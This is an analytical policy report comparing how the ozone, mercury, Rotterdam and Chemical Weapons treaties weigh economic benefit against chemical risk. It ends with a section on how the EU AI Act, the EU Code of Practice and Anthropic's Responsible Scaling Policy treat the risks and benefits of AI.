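The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) notes that substitutes existed for many but not all uses of HFCs. The parties therefore chose a phase-down, which leaves a permanent allowance, and set four timetables. Each country's limit is a percentage of its baseline, which is its average HFC use in certain years plus an allowance for HCFCs.

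| Countries | Baseline years for HFCs | First limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 90% from 2019 | 15% from 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus and three Central Asian countries | 2011–2013 | 95% from 2020 | 15% from 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2020–2022 | 100% from 2024 | 20% from 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2024–2026 | 100% from 2028 | 15% from 2047 |

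Some very hot countries can also claim an exemption for certain kinds of air conditioning, because the available substitutes may not perform well enough there.

The limits apply to the combined warming effect of all HFCs. A tonne of HFC-134a, a common coolant, counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of HFC-152a counts as 124. A country can therefore use about eleven and a half tonnes of HFC-152a for each tonne of HFC-134a it gives up. Governments do not have to prove to other parties that each remaining use is essential. They can let industries with good substitutes switch first and save the allowance for industries that lack them.

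This flexibility lets countries use their allowances for trivial purposes, and a baseline set in future years rewards them for using more before those years end. World production and consumption of HFCs nevertheless peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. By mid-November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

Money can also make a substitute feasible. The Protocol's Multilateral Fund helps developing countries pay for new equipment and training. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029. Without the fund, more governments could reasonably have said they could not afford to switch.

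### The EU criteria and dental amalgam

In April 2024 the European Commission published criteria for essential uses of the most harmful chemicals. They closely follow both parts of the ozone treaty's test. The criteria do not bind anyone until a particular EU law adopts them.

The EU criteria differ most from the methyl bromide test in how they judge alternatives. The EU looks at whether a substitute performs well enough for society, even if it performs less well than the original. Ski wax without PFAS, for example, may be slower but still adequate. The methyl bromide test depends on whether an alternative is available to the particular user and suits that user's circumstances, so a grower with difficult soil can qualify even if the country would have plenty of strawberries without that farm.

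The Minamata Convention of 2013, which controls mercury, covers dental amalgam, a filling material that is about half mercury. People need fillings, so the debate was almost entirely about alternatives. The original treaty only required countries to reduce amalgam use, by choosing at least two measures from a list that included promoting mercury-free fillings and research into better ones. In 2022 the parties added restrictions on its use in children under 15 and in pregnant or breastfeeding women, unless the dentist considers it necessary. In November 2025 they agreed to phase out amalgam worldwide by 2034, four years later than African countries had proposed.

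Governments knew that mercury was toxic long before they adopted the Minamata Convention in 2013. The convention's parties restricted dental amalgam before a perfect substitute existed, but waited to set an end date. By 2025, many dentists had stopped using amalgam, and the EU had ended most uses. Resin fillings still tend to cost more and take longer to place, which matters where dentists are scarce, so the extra years have a reasonable purpose.

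### Listing, exemption or delay

If the ozone negotiators had refused to list any chemical that lacked a full set of substitutes, inhalers alone could have kept CFCs off the list in 1987. Inhalers accounted for about 1 percent of consumption, but keeping CFCs off the list for their sake would also have protected the use of CFCs in fridges, foam and hairspray. This is the main reason that lacking an alternative should not prevent a chemical from being listed. The case for blocking a listing is stronger when it would unavoidably restrict the vital use itself, as many doctors feared with ketamine, but even then it is usually better to write a workable exemption.

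Alternatives are much more useful as a ground for exemption. The parties could exempt a stated amount for a stated purpose, review it regularly and reduce it when a substitute arrived. But exemptions take work, because governments have to prepare requests almost a year ahead and TEAP has to examine them. That was manageable for inhalers and strawberries, but would not have been manageable for every kind of air conditioner in nearly 200 countries.

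A delay suits that situation better, since it applies automatically and gives manufacturers a date to plan for. But it gives the same extra time to companies that could switch immediately. Unlike a delay with no interim limit, the Kigali timetables reduce this problem by lowering the limit in steps, which pushes companies to replace the easiest uses first.

### Who must show that no alternative exists

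Under the ozone treaty, a government that wants an essential-use or critical-use exemption must justify it, whereas parties to the Stockholm Convention need not justify theirs. The ozone treaty's rule is better because users know most about their own needs and have little reason to volunteer that they could manage without the chemical.

Because nobody can prove that no alternative exists anywhere, the methyl bromide rules also require evidence that someone is looking for one. Developed countries must show that they have research programmes to develop and introduce alternatives, a requirement that the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/9* repeats. Developing countries may lack the money or expertise for such research, so Decision IX/6 lets them show instead that they have applied for help.

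Country-by-country requests do not suit every use. Aircraft carry halon, a fire-fighting gas. Production for this purpose stopped long ago, so airlines rely on recycled stocks, which TEAP expects to run out in 2035, give or take four years. Since aircraft may be serviced abroad, no single government can work out how much halon its airlines will need each year. TEAP has suggested that the parties consider whether to change the procedure before a country has to apply.

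### Whether controls bring forth substitutes

A ban can change which alternatives are available, so a list made beforehand may become outdated. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as a treaty became more likely. Inhaler makers had no adequate alternative to CFCs for hundreds of millions of patients in 1996, but they had replaced CFCs completely by 2016.

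This does not prove that controls can produce a substitute for every use. Chemists already knew about HFC-134a, and regulation gave companies a reason to manufacture it at scale. The large CFC producers could also sell the replacements, while methyl bromide producers mostly stood to lose a product. Aviation is the clearest counterexample. Decades after developed countries stopped making new halon, TEAP knows of no new fire-fighting agent under development, although a blend based on an existing one may work in cargo holds. Airlines have been able to wait because they can use recycled halon, and certifying any new system for aircraft takes years.

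Negotiators should therefore expect current lists of alternatives to be too pessimistic where the market is large and a likely replacement is already known. They have less reason to be optimistic about small, safety-critical uses.

### Substitutes that do harm

The 1992 test requires an alternative to be acceptable for the environment and health, but that judgement can change. HFCs, for example, helped solve the ozone problem but later became a climate problem. The parties had some awareness of this risk, since they asked TEAP in 1992 to report on the warming effects of substitutes. HFC-134a was still an improvement, because the CFC it often replaced warms the climate more than seven times as much per kilogram. Rejecting HFC-134a for its warming effect would have prolonged the use of that CFC.

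Inhaler makers now have to change propellants again. At least ten companies are developing inhalers that use HFC-152a or a newer gas, HFO-1234ze(E), and the first has gone on sale in the United Kingdom. TEAP warns that small manufacturers in poorer countries may struggle to make the switch. HFO-1234ze(E) is also a PFAS under the definition in the EU's proposed restriction, while HFC-152a is not. The problem extends well beyond inhalers, because nearly a third of the gases that the Protocol controls can be classified as PFAS, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

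The EU's proposed ban could also remove replacements for halon. In its March 2026 draft opinion, the EU's economic committee, SEAC, recommended a 12-year exemption for one replacement in hand-held aircraft extinguishers. It proposed none for the blend that might replace halon in cargo holds. If the EU bans that blend, aircraft makers may have to rely on halon for longer. Governments might then eventually have to ask for new production of a chemical they phased out to protect the ozone layer.

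## Treaties without a separate economic stage

The ozone treaty's exemption rules covered cost and substitutes, so governments could argue openly about both when growers asked for more methyl bromide. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 has no stage for these arguments, and governments have raised them during the final decision instead. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also has no separate economic stage, but its guidelines for listing a chemical take into account how much of it industry makes.

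### How a chemical gets onto the Rotterdam list

The Rotterdam Convention covers trade in chemicals that some countries have already banned or severely restricted. The text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Rotterdam Convention* (2004), sets out these steps:

1. A government that bans or severely restricts a chemical to protect health or the environment notifies the treaty's secretariat within 90 days.
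2. Once the secretariat has complete notifications from two different regions of the world, it sends them to the Chemical Review Committee, whose members are government-designated experts in managing chemicals.
3. The committee checks the notifications against the criteria in Annex II.
4. If they pass, the committee recommends listing the chemical in Annex III and drafts a guidance document for importing countries.
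5. The conference of the parties decides.

A developing country can also propose a pesticide formulation by itself if the product has caused harm under local conditions of use.

After a listing, which does not itself ban the chemical, each party has nine months to state whether it will accept imports, refuse them or accept them on conditions. Exporting countries must make their companies comply with that decision. A country that refuses imports must also stop producing the chemical for its own market, so it cannot use the procedure to protect a domestic manufacturer.

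Under Annex II, the committee reviews the notifying government's risk evaluation rather than assessing the chemical itself. It confirms that the government acted on an evaluation that used recognised scientific methods and reflected conditions in that country. It also considers whether the restriction reduced the risk significantly, whether the reasons for it apply elsewhere, and whether the chemical is still traded internationally.

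These criteria include neither cost nor alternatives. A notification may include an assessment of socioeconomic effects and information on substitutes, and the secretariat collects information on other ways to control pests when a country proposes a pesticide formulation. But the committee has no instruction to weigh any of this information.

This omission makes sense because each importing government can weigh a chemical's harms against its benefits after the listing, so the treaty does not need a worldwide judgement on that balance. Suppose two countries ban the imaginary solvent tervane, and the conference lists it. A country with cheap substitutes can refuse imports, while one that cannot afford to reline its water mains can continue importing it, knowing that it can cause cancer.

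### The consensus rule

The Chemical Review Committee can adopt a recommendation by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. The conference can amend the main text, and every annex except Annex III, by a three-fourths vote. Amending Annex III requires consensus, so one government can stop a listing without having to show that the chemical fails the criteria.

The negotiators may have seen consensus as the price of giving parties no right to opt out of a listing.

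### Chrysotile asbestos

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is used mainly in cement products such as roofing sheets and pipes. It made up about 94 percent of the asbestos the world used in 2006, according to Scoop's *UN-Backed Treaty Defers Decision On Status Of Deadly Form Of Asbestos*, and the trade was worth roughly $600 million a year. The WHO estimated at the time that asbestos of all kinds killed at least 90,000 people a year.

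Governments had already agreed to list the five other forms of asbestos. Crocidolite was in the original annex, and they added the other four before the treaty took effect, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 20–24 June 2011* (2011).

The committee recommended listing chrysotile in February 2005, after reviewing notifications from Australia, Chile and several European governments. It finished the guidance document a year later. In October 2006 the conference agreed that chrysotile met the criteria but could not agree to list it. The chronology in the Rotterdam Convention's *Chrysotile asbestos* shows the same result at every conference through 2023. The 2025 conference was the tenth in a row with that result.

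The objectors changed over time. The table draws on Insurance Journal (2011), *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos* in The Irish Times and, for 2023, *UN Convention Defiled* by the anti-asbestos campaigner Laurie Kazan-Allen.

| Conference | Governments reported as objecting |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine |
| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam |
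| 2013 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Ukraine, Vietnam, Zimbabwe |
| 2023 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Zimbabwe |

In 2025 many parties supported listing chrysotile and six opposed it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), which does not name the six. The conference put chrysotile on the agenda for its next meeting, planned for April 2027 in Panama.

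The objectors have mostly argued that the science is incomplete, that workers can handle chrysotile safely under controlled conditions, and that nobody has shown the substitutes to be safer. The scientific argument has some merit, since chrysotile fibres clear from the lungs faster than those of other asbestos minerals and, fibre for fibre, seem less likely to cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. However, they still cause cancer, and the Annex II criteria do not require a chemical to be as potent as others on the list.

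### Science or economics?

Critics say that countries used the veto to protect the economic interests that the criteria had left out. Canada is the best evidence for this. It mined and exported chrysotile for more than a century and opposed the listing in 2006 and 2011. In September 2012 a new government in Quebec, the only province with chrysotile mines, promised to end the industry. Within days, although the science had not changed, the federal government announced that it would no longer oppose the listing. The minister responsible gave Quebec's decision as the reason.

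Canada's own health officials also saw the weakness in the argument about controlled use. They advised in 2006 that listing chrysotile would be consistent with controlled use, since an importing country can handle a dangerous material carefully only if it knows about the danger.

India's position is harder to explain. It supported the listing in 2011 but was among the objectors by 2013. The Rotterdam Convention Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, has urged the Indian government to support the listing again. An economic motive for objecting is plausible because India imports large amounts of chrysotile for roofing, but it had the same motive in 2011.

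The 2006 agreement that chrysotile met the criteria also counts against the scientific objection, though less than it seems to. Kazakhstan, Russia and Zimbabwe joined the treaty later, so they can fairly say that they did not concede the point. But the criteria concern whether the notifying governments based their bans on proper risk evaluations, and newer members have not had to accept any general verdict on chrysotile.

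On balance, the economic explanation for chrysotile is convincing. The main exporters, Russia and Kazakhstan, have consistently opposed listing it, and the one exporter that stopped mining it also dropped its objection. Governments listed the forms of asbestos that hardly anyone sold but failed to list chrysotile, which many countries still bought.

Governments openly gave economic reasons for opposing the listing of several pesticides. The United Nations' *Draft report of the Conference of the Parties to the Rotterdam Convention* (2025) records objections to listing the weedkillers paraquat and acetochlor, the fungicide iprodione and the insecticide chlorpyrifos. Objectors argued that farmers had no affordable alternative and that food supplies would suffer. One delegate wanted more analysis of the effect on mercury-producing countries before the conference listed mercury.

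Some of the same debates also included scientific objections. One delegate said that the risk evaluation for paraquat formulations had used a product unlike those now on sale, and blamed the harm on incorrect use of protective equipment. That objection bears on the criteria, and it could be correct even when raised by a government with a large paraquat market.

### What a listing costs

Supporters of listing answered the economic objections by repeating that a listing is not a ban. The European Union cited a study that found no conclusive evidence that listing affects pesticide prices or trade. Opponents replied that listing works as an indirect barrier. Brazil said that WHO and FAO guidelines treat a Rotterdam listing as one sign that a pesticide is "highly hazardous", and that private certification schemes then refuse produce grown with it. Observers disputed this, saying that the main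 certifiers had already classed the pending chemicals as hazardous.

This is a factual disagreement that an economist could investigate. The conference asked for FAO and WHO experts to answer questions, but none were available, and it finally asked the secretariat to gather information. A socioeconomic evaluation would have been useful even though the treaty bans nothing, because governments kept acting on a claim about costs that no expert body had tested.

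Governments had some information about substitutes for chrysotile. The committee had a report from a WHO workshop on them in 2006, and the secretariat's website has ten parts of the American study behind EPA's 1989 asbestos ban. But no committee was responsible for comparing this material with the objectors' claims, and no government had to respond to it.

Chlorpyrifos shows how much the decision rules matter. In the same fortnight of 2025, governments listed it under the Stockholm Convention for worldwide elimination, with exemptions, but failed to list it under the Rotterdam Convention for information exchange. Russia objected that it did not meet the Rotterdam criteria. Under the Stockholm rules, governments that still wanted the insecticide could ask for an exemption or opt out, and could ultimately have been outvoted. Under the Rotterdam rules, they could only accept or reject the listing.

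### Attempts to change the rule

In 2017 a group of African governments proposed letting the conference list a chemical by a three-fourths vote. Hazards, a British magazine on workplace safety, reports that governments friendly to the asbestos industry vetoed the change. They had no formal veto, because the treaty allows a three-fourths vote on amendments to its main text once efforts at consensus have failed, but the conference did not hold such a vote.

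Australia, Switzerland and Mali led another attempt in 2023. They proposed a new annex for chemicals that met the criteria but lacked consensus. Three fourths of the parties could have added a chemical to this annex, and exporters would then have needed the importing country's explicit consent. Opponents did not want to weaken the consensus rule or create two classes of listed chemicals, and this attempt also failed.

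Neither reform could have forced the exporters to cooperate. An amendment to the main text binds only the countries that ratify it, and any party can reject a new annex. An annex that depends on changes to the main text also has to wait until those changes take effect, which requires ratification by three fourths of the parties. Russia and Kazakhstan could have stayed outside either arrangement and kept exporting chrysotile as before. Importers that joined would mainly have gained a firmer assurance from the exporters that also joined.

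In 2025, Kazakhstan proposed that if three conferences in a row failed to settle an item, it should no longer go on the next agenda automatically, although a government could bring it back with new notifications and data. Kazakhstan said this would save time and keep the listing process scientifically up to date. Many governments did not support the proposal. Some argued that dropping a chemical from the agenda merely for lack of consensus would undermine the listing criteria and weaken the treaty.

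The insecticide carbosulfan is a good test of the rule that Kazakhstan proposed and then withdrew. The conference failed to list carbosulfan at four meetings from 2017 to 2023, then listed it in 2025 with no opposition. Kazakhstan's rule would have taken it off the agenda after the third failure.

Several governments instead suggested a vote after three failed attempts to reach consensus. Others insisted on consensus and said the conference should reconsider a deadlocked chemical only if new scientific information appeared. That condition would be reasonable for a deadlock about science, but for chrysotile it would let a government block a listing for economic reasons and then require its opponents to produce more toxicology.

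### Commercial use in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Rotterdam criteria, deliberate misuse is not in itself an adequate reason to list a chemical, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention is about deliberate misuse. The Convention forbids states to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply.

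According to the arms control website The Trench, the treaty prohibits certain purposes rather than the toxic chemicals themselves, an approach known as the general purpose criterion. The ban therefore does not depend on a list. Any toxic chemical is a weapon if someone makes or keeps it to poison people, but states may use the same chemical for industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful purposes.

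The treaty also has three schedules of chemicals, which determine what further controls apply, such as reports to the OPCW, inspections and restrictions on trade. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* says that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Its guidelines for choosing a schedule consider whether anyone has used the chemical as a weapon, how toxic it is, and how close it is to a finished weapon. They also consider its commercial use:

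- Schedule 1 is for chemicals with "little or no use" for permitted purposes.
- Schedule 2 is for chemicals "not produced in large commercial quantities" for permitted purposes.
- Schedule 3 is for chemicals that "may be produced in large commercial quantities" for them.

The effect is easiest to see with four chemicals. Information on the peaceful uses of the scheduled ones comes from the OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), and the inspection thresholds come from the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists.

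| Chemical | Schedule | Role in weapons | Peaceful use | Routine control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin | 1 | Nerve agent | Almost none | A country may hold at most one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together |
| Thiodiglycol | 2 | Ingredient of mustard gas | Inks, dyes and plastics | Inspection of sites that make, process or use more than 10 tonnes a year |
| Phosgene | 3 | Choking agent | Foams, coatings, plastics and medicines | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year, with random inspections of sites that make more than 200 |
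| Chlorine | None | Choking agent | Water treatment and much of the chemical industry | None under the schedules |

Sarin's immediate ingredients are also in Schedule 1. The OPCW's guide, which names the products that industry makes from each ingredient, lists "Nothing" for these.

Thiodiglycol has only a few commercial users, so inspectors can visit the sites that use it as well as those that make it. Members of the treaty may trade it only with one another. Iraq's use of imported thiodiglycol to make mustard gas in the 1980s is a good reason for this restriction.

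Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, yet it is controlled much less strictly than thiodiglycol, which is not itself a weapon. Germany released about 160 tonnes of chlorine in the first large gas attack, near Ypres in April 1915, according to the EU Institute for Security Studies. A plant that made 160 tonnes of phosgene, a more poisonous gas, in a year would have to declare it but would fall below the threshold for routine inspection. Negotiators accepted this because a low threshold would have made a great many ordinary factories subject to inspection.

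### Why chlorine is not on the schedules

The guidelines do not fully explain why chlorine is unscheduled. Armies have used it as a weapon and industry makes it in very large quantities, so it would fit Schedule 3. The negotiators probably judged that reports on a chemical used at waterworks and factories everywhere would cost a great deal and reveal little. The treaty's reporting rule for large producers of unscheduled organic chemicals does not apply to chlorine either, because it contains no carbon.

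Using chlorine as a weapon is illegal under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the treaty's schedules do not list it. In *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, the OPCW uses chlorine as its example of an unscheduled chemical that states may need to control to keep it from people who would misuse it. OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Syria had joined the treaty in 2013, so the attack violated it.

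### Lighter inspection without permission to misuse

Commercial value has a narrower effect under the Chemical Weapons Convention than under the ozone treaty or the Stockholm Convention. An exemption for DDT or CFC inhalers allows some of the harm the treaty is meant to prevent, because the chemical escapes during the permitted use. Phosgene's commercial value means its makers get fewer inspections, but using it as a weapon remains banned.

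The guidelines also require much less than a socioeconomic evaluation, since nobody has to compare benefits with harm or look for alternatives. Officials can look up production volume, whereas judging whether a use is worth its risks invites lobbying. However, a large production volume reduces scrutiny of a chemical even though it also gives a would-be poisoner more places to get it.

The treaty can accommodate small but valuable uses of a chemical without moving it to a lower schedule. One of the nitrogen mustards in Schedule 1 is also a cancer drug, and the treaty allows production for medical purposes within the one-tonne limit. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison in the same schedule, is needed in tiny amounts to test seafood. States used to have to give 30 days' notice before sending any saxitoxin abroad, but they later changed the rule to let laboratories ship up to 5 milligrams for medical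 and diagnostic purposes without the wait.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for adding a chemical to its schedules has no separate economic stage. A state proposes the change, and the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 governments, makes a recommendation. If the council favours the change and no state objects within 90 days, it is approved. If a state objects, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. A single government therefore cannot block the change, although it could under the Rotterdam Convention.

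The conference of the states parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention first added chemicals to the treaty's schedules in 2019, when it listed the Novichok nerve agents and some related compounds after the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury, England. These chemicals had almost no commercial market, so their listing is weak evidence of how governments would respond to a proposal for tighter controls on a chemical as profitable as phosgene.

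The arrangement depends on telling permitted purposes from prohibited ones. Inspectors can compare a factory's declared stocks with its output of foam or dye, and a cylinder of chlorine on a helicopter serves no permitted purpose. The same approach would not work for tervane, because the cancers it causes come from using it to clean kitchens as the label directs.

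## How current AI rules treat risk and benefit

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a chemical's commercial use affects which schedule governments put it on. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the European Commission to consider benefits when it adds a use of AI to the list of high-risk uses, but benefits are not among the criteria for designating a particular AI model as a systemic risk. The company that built a model mostly decides whether to release it, usually following a safety policy it wrote itself.

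### Adding a high-risk use

Annex III of the AI Act lists uses of AI in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. Listing a use requires companies to manage the risks, check their data, allow for human oversight and register the system, but does not ban the use.

The Commission can add uses under Article 7, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* reproduces in full. (The institute is a non-profit group concerned with risks from advanced technology.) A new use must fall within an area that Annex III already covers. It must also pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the risk from the uses already listed. To judge the size of the risk, the Commission has to take eleven criteria into account:

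| Subject | Criteria in Article 7 |
|---|---|
| The system and its use | (a) its intended purpose; (b) how widely people use it or are likely to; (c) the data it processes, especially sensitive personal data; (d) how autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override it |
| The harm | (e) harm or serious concern so far; (f) how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect; (i) how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome |
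| The people affected | (g) whether they depend on the outcome and cannot opt out; (h) whether they are vulnerable or have little power |
| Benefit | (j) the "magnitude and likelihood of benefit" to individuals, groups or society |
| Existing law | (k) whether EU law already provides redress and prevents or greatly reduces the risk |

Most of these criteria concern risk, since they cover the extent of use and the people exposed as well as what the system can do. Benefit is on the same list, with no guidance on how much weight to give it. Formally, the Commission considers benefit when it assesses how large the risk is, rather than deciding separately whether the benefit justifies the risk. If it decided not to list a dangerous but useful system, its official conclusion would be that the system was less risky than those on the list. The public could not tell whether the Commission thought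 the system fairly safe or too valuable to burden. Justice Scalia gave a similar warning about cost in the American air pollution case.

Some benefits belong in a risk assessment. Criterion (j) includes improvements in product safety, and if a control system causes one factory accident a year but prevents ten, the assessment should measure its net effect on safety. The WHO's experts make a similar comparison when they weigh a drug's medical uses against its dangers. But criterion (j) covers every kind of benefit, including lower prices and faster service, which do nothing for the people the system harms.

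The criterion also focuses on the wrong quantity. Suppose insurers use AI to price home insurance, which Annex III does not list, and this saves customers €400 million a year. If complying with the high-risk rules cost the insurers €20 million, they would keep using the software, so a listing would cost society about €20 million. The owners of a very useful system may be the ones who can most easily afford the safeguards, yet Article 7 makes the Commission consider the €400 million and mentions neither the cost of compliance nor the available alternatives.

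A use's benefits could keep it off the list more easily than they could get it removed. The Commission can remove a use only if the use no longer poses a significant risk, judged by the same eleven criteria, and removing it does not lower the overall protection of health, safety and rights. Usefulness alone cannot satisfy the second condition.

The Commission both assesses possible additions to the list and decides whether to make them. Article 7 does not require an opinion from expert committees like those that advise on chemicals under REACH. The European Parliament or the Council can block an addition by objecting within three months, or six if either extends the period. The Commission must review the list every year (European Commission, 2025), but Article 7 applies only from 2 December 2027, so there is no record yet of how much weight the Commission gives to benefit.

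### Designating a model

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, as the models behind chatbots can. The Act puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with equivalent impact. These companies must test their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

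Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, sets out two routes to this status. A model qualifies if technical tests show that it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

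A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 calculations, just under the threshold. Doubling the parameters raises this to 1.8 × 10^25, above the threshold. Neither figure shows that the model can do anything dangerous. Training computation is an easy substitute for a hazard assessment, but it becomes less reliable as developers learn to get more from the same computation. The Act therefore requires the Commission to update the threshold.

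Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, lists the criteria for a Commission designation: the number of parameters, the training data, the computation used, the kinds of input and output, test results (including autonomy and access to tools), reach in the EU market and the number of registered users. The criteria do not include benefit or any particular harm, although they do mention biological sequences as a type of input or output.

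Commercial success counts in favour of designation. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Large-scale production of a chemical has the opposite effect under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The AI rule makes more sense as a measure of risk, because a fault in a widely used model can affect more people. Designation is also less harsh than a ban, because a company can keep selling a designated model.

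A company can contest the classification in two ways:

- If its model meets the test for high-impact capabilities, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue in the notification that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the company fails to demonstrate this, the classification stands.
- If the Commission has designated the model using Annex XIII, the company can ask for a reassessment after six months. It needs objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the company must wait at least another six months to ask again.

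In both cases the argument has to be about risk. For example, a company could point out that its model handles only protein structures and cannot write code, but it would gain nothing by showing that the model helps discover medicines.

### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment left Article 7, the rules for designating models and both sets of criteria unchanged (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Economic concerns affected the timetable and the definitions instead.

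The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. According to its recitals, technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law also narrowed the term "safety component", which helps determine whether AI inside a product is high-risk. Software that only assists users or improves efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The recitals justify this change by citing over-broad classification, which is an argument about risk, although the change also saves companies money.

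Delaying the duties was a more honest way to help companies than declaring the listed uses safe would have been. But the delay applies equally to companies that were ready and those that were not, as a fixed phase-out date does in the ozone treaty. It also means that people subject to high-risk systems wait longer for protection.

The same law bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company that did not design its system to make such material can avoid the ban by having adequate safeguards, but not by showing that the system is useful.

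Article 46 of the Act also lets a national authority temporarily permit a company or public body to use a high-risk system before the usual conformity checks are finished. The authority must have an exceptional reason, such as public security, human health or the protection of key industrial assets, and must first conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. A system's value to society can therefore speed up access to it, but does not exempt it from those requirements.

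### When a developer may accept a systemic risk

The Act does not spell out how a company should decide that a systemic risk is low enough. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety chapter, and they describe it in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute as a voluntary way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that signs must take these steps before it puts a model on the market:

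1. It identifies the systemic risks. These always include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could happen, and estimating the probability and severity.
3. It determines whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. If any is not, it adds safeguards and goes through the steps again.

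For the third step, the company must set measurable tiers in advance, based mainly on what a model can do, with at least one tier beyond the model's present abilities. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards. The company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict the model, withdraw it or make it safer.

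The rules for accepting a risk do not mention benefits. They require the company to consider "at least" what it learned from identifying and analysing the risks, which does not exclude other information. But the company also has to justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and even a large benefit does not reduce the risk. On the most natural reading, a company cannot use a model's value to justify accepting an otherwise unacceptable risk.

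The company writes the tiers itself, which weakens this protection. A developer that expects large profits or medical advances could set a more permissive tier from the start and describe it as a judgement about risk. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the company's reasoning and can question it. The Office would need to do so because the code does not define "acceptable".

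Benefits have a clearer place in the choice of safeguards. The code's recitals encourage developers to find methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". For example, a developer could block instructions for making a virus more dangerous but still answer questions about vaccines. This can protect a valuable use without changing the developer's estimate of the danger, as with the deadlines for asbestos in chlorine plants.

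Under AI rules, a freely available substitute for a dangerous model can also be a reason to relax controls, because people who want to misuse the model can use the substitute instead. For example, a company need not follow the code's rules against theft for a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. Under the chemical treaties, by contrast, a good substitute for a CFC was a reason to end its use.

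### Anthropic's risk reports

Most leading developers have a safety policy that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, discusses benefits more openly than most. One of its thresholds is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A model crosses another threshold, for automating AI research, if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress.

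The cost limit makes an economic fact part of a finding about danger, as the WHO's test for coca leaf does. This is reasonable, since companies will not use automated researchers widely if the cost is far too high. The limit does not depend on whether automated research is worth having.

Anthropic used to separate the decisions more clearly. The contents of an earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* list a "Capability Decision" and, later, a "Safeguards Decision". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by a research organisation that studies AI governance, explains that the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this system with regular risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers:

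1. the remaining risk from each kind of threat after safeguards, and whether a model has crossed a threshold;
2. the overall risk;
3. whether the benefits justify the risks, and if so why.

The order separates the two kinds of reasoning on paper, much as the American committee of 1983 recommended. A reader can accept Anthropic's estimate of the danger and still reject its view of the benefits. Comparing risks and benefits openly also gives the company less reason to understate a risk, because admitting the risk does not automatically stop the model's release.

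But the same two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy), decide both whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to release the model. The American toxics law also leaves both decisions to one agency, but unlike Anthropic, which sells the models it assesses, that agency does not profit from the chemical and has to answer to the courts. Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information. They must have no financial interest in the company and can publish their criticism, but they cannot stop a release.

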